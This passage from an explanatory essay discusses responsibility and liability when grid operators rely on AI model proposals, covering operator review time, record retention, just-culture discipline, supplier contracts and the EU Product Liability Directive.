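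Operators also need time to check the model's proposals. A manager who gives an operator more proposals than anyone could check is partly responsible for the resulting decisions. If the company lets the software handle harmless cases by itself, the head of operations should sign the rules for those cases and answer for the results.

Good records make it harder to blame the wrong person. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for a major investigation. The final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 didn't appear until 2026. After a serious event, companies should stop all routine deletion and keep the records until every investigation and legal claim has ended. They also need a way to rerun the old version of the model on the saved data. If a supplier hosts the model and has since replaced it, investigators may be able to read the recommendation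 but not test what caused it.

If managers judge performance by recorded approval times, operators may learn to wait four minutes before approving a plan they haven't studied. It is safer to use the records mainly for learning and to discipline people only for recklessness or deliberate violations, which still gives operators a reason to be careful. European aviation law takes a similar approach, known as "just culture", which protects staff who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent.

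Grid companies have to negotiate much of the liability themselves. A supplier's contract may require the customer to verify all output before use, but the supplier can cause that check to fail. In the corridor case, the operator verified the plan using data that the supplier's update had corrupted. The contract should make the supplier liable for undisclosed changes and for known faults it failed to report, and the grid company liable for its own data, training and staffing.

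The law is also moving towards shared liability. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. People who suffer injury or damage to private property can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. They must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive doesn't cover a grid company's own business losses, such as the cost of emergency redispatch, so the company can recover those from the supplier only if the contract or national law allows it.
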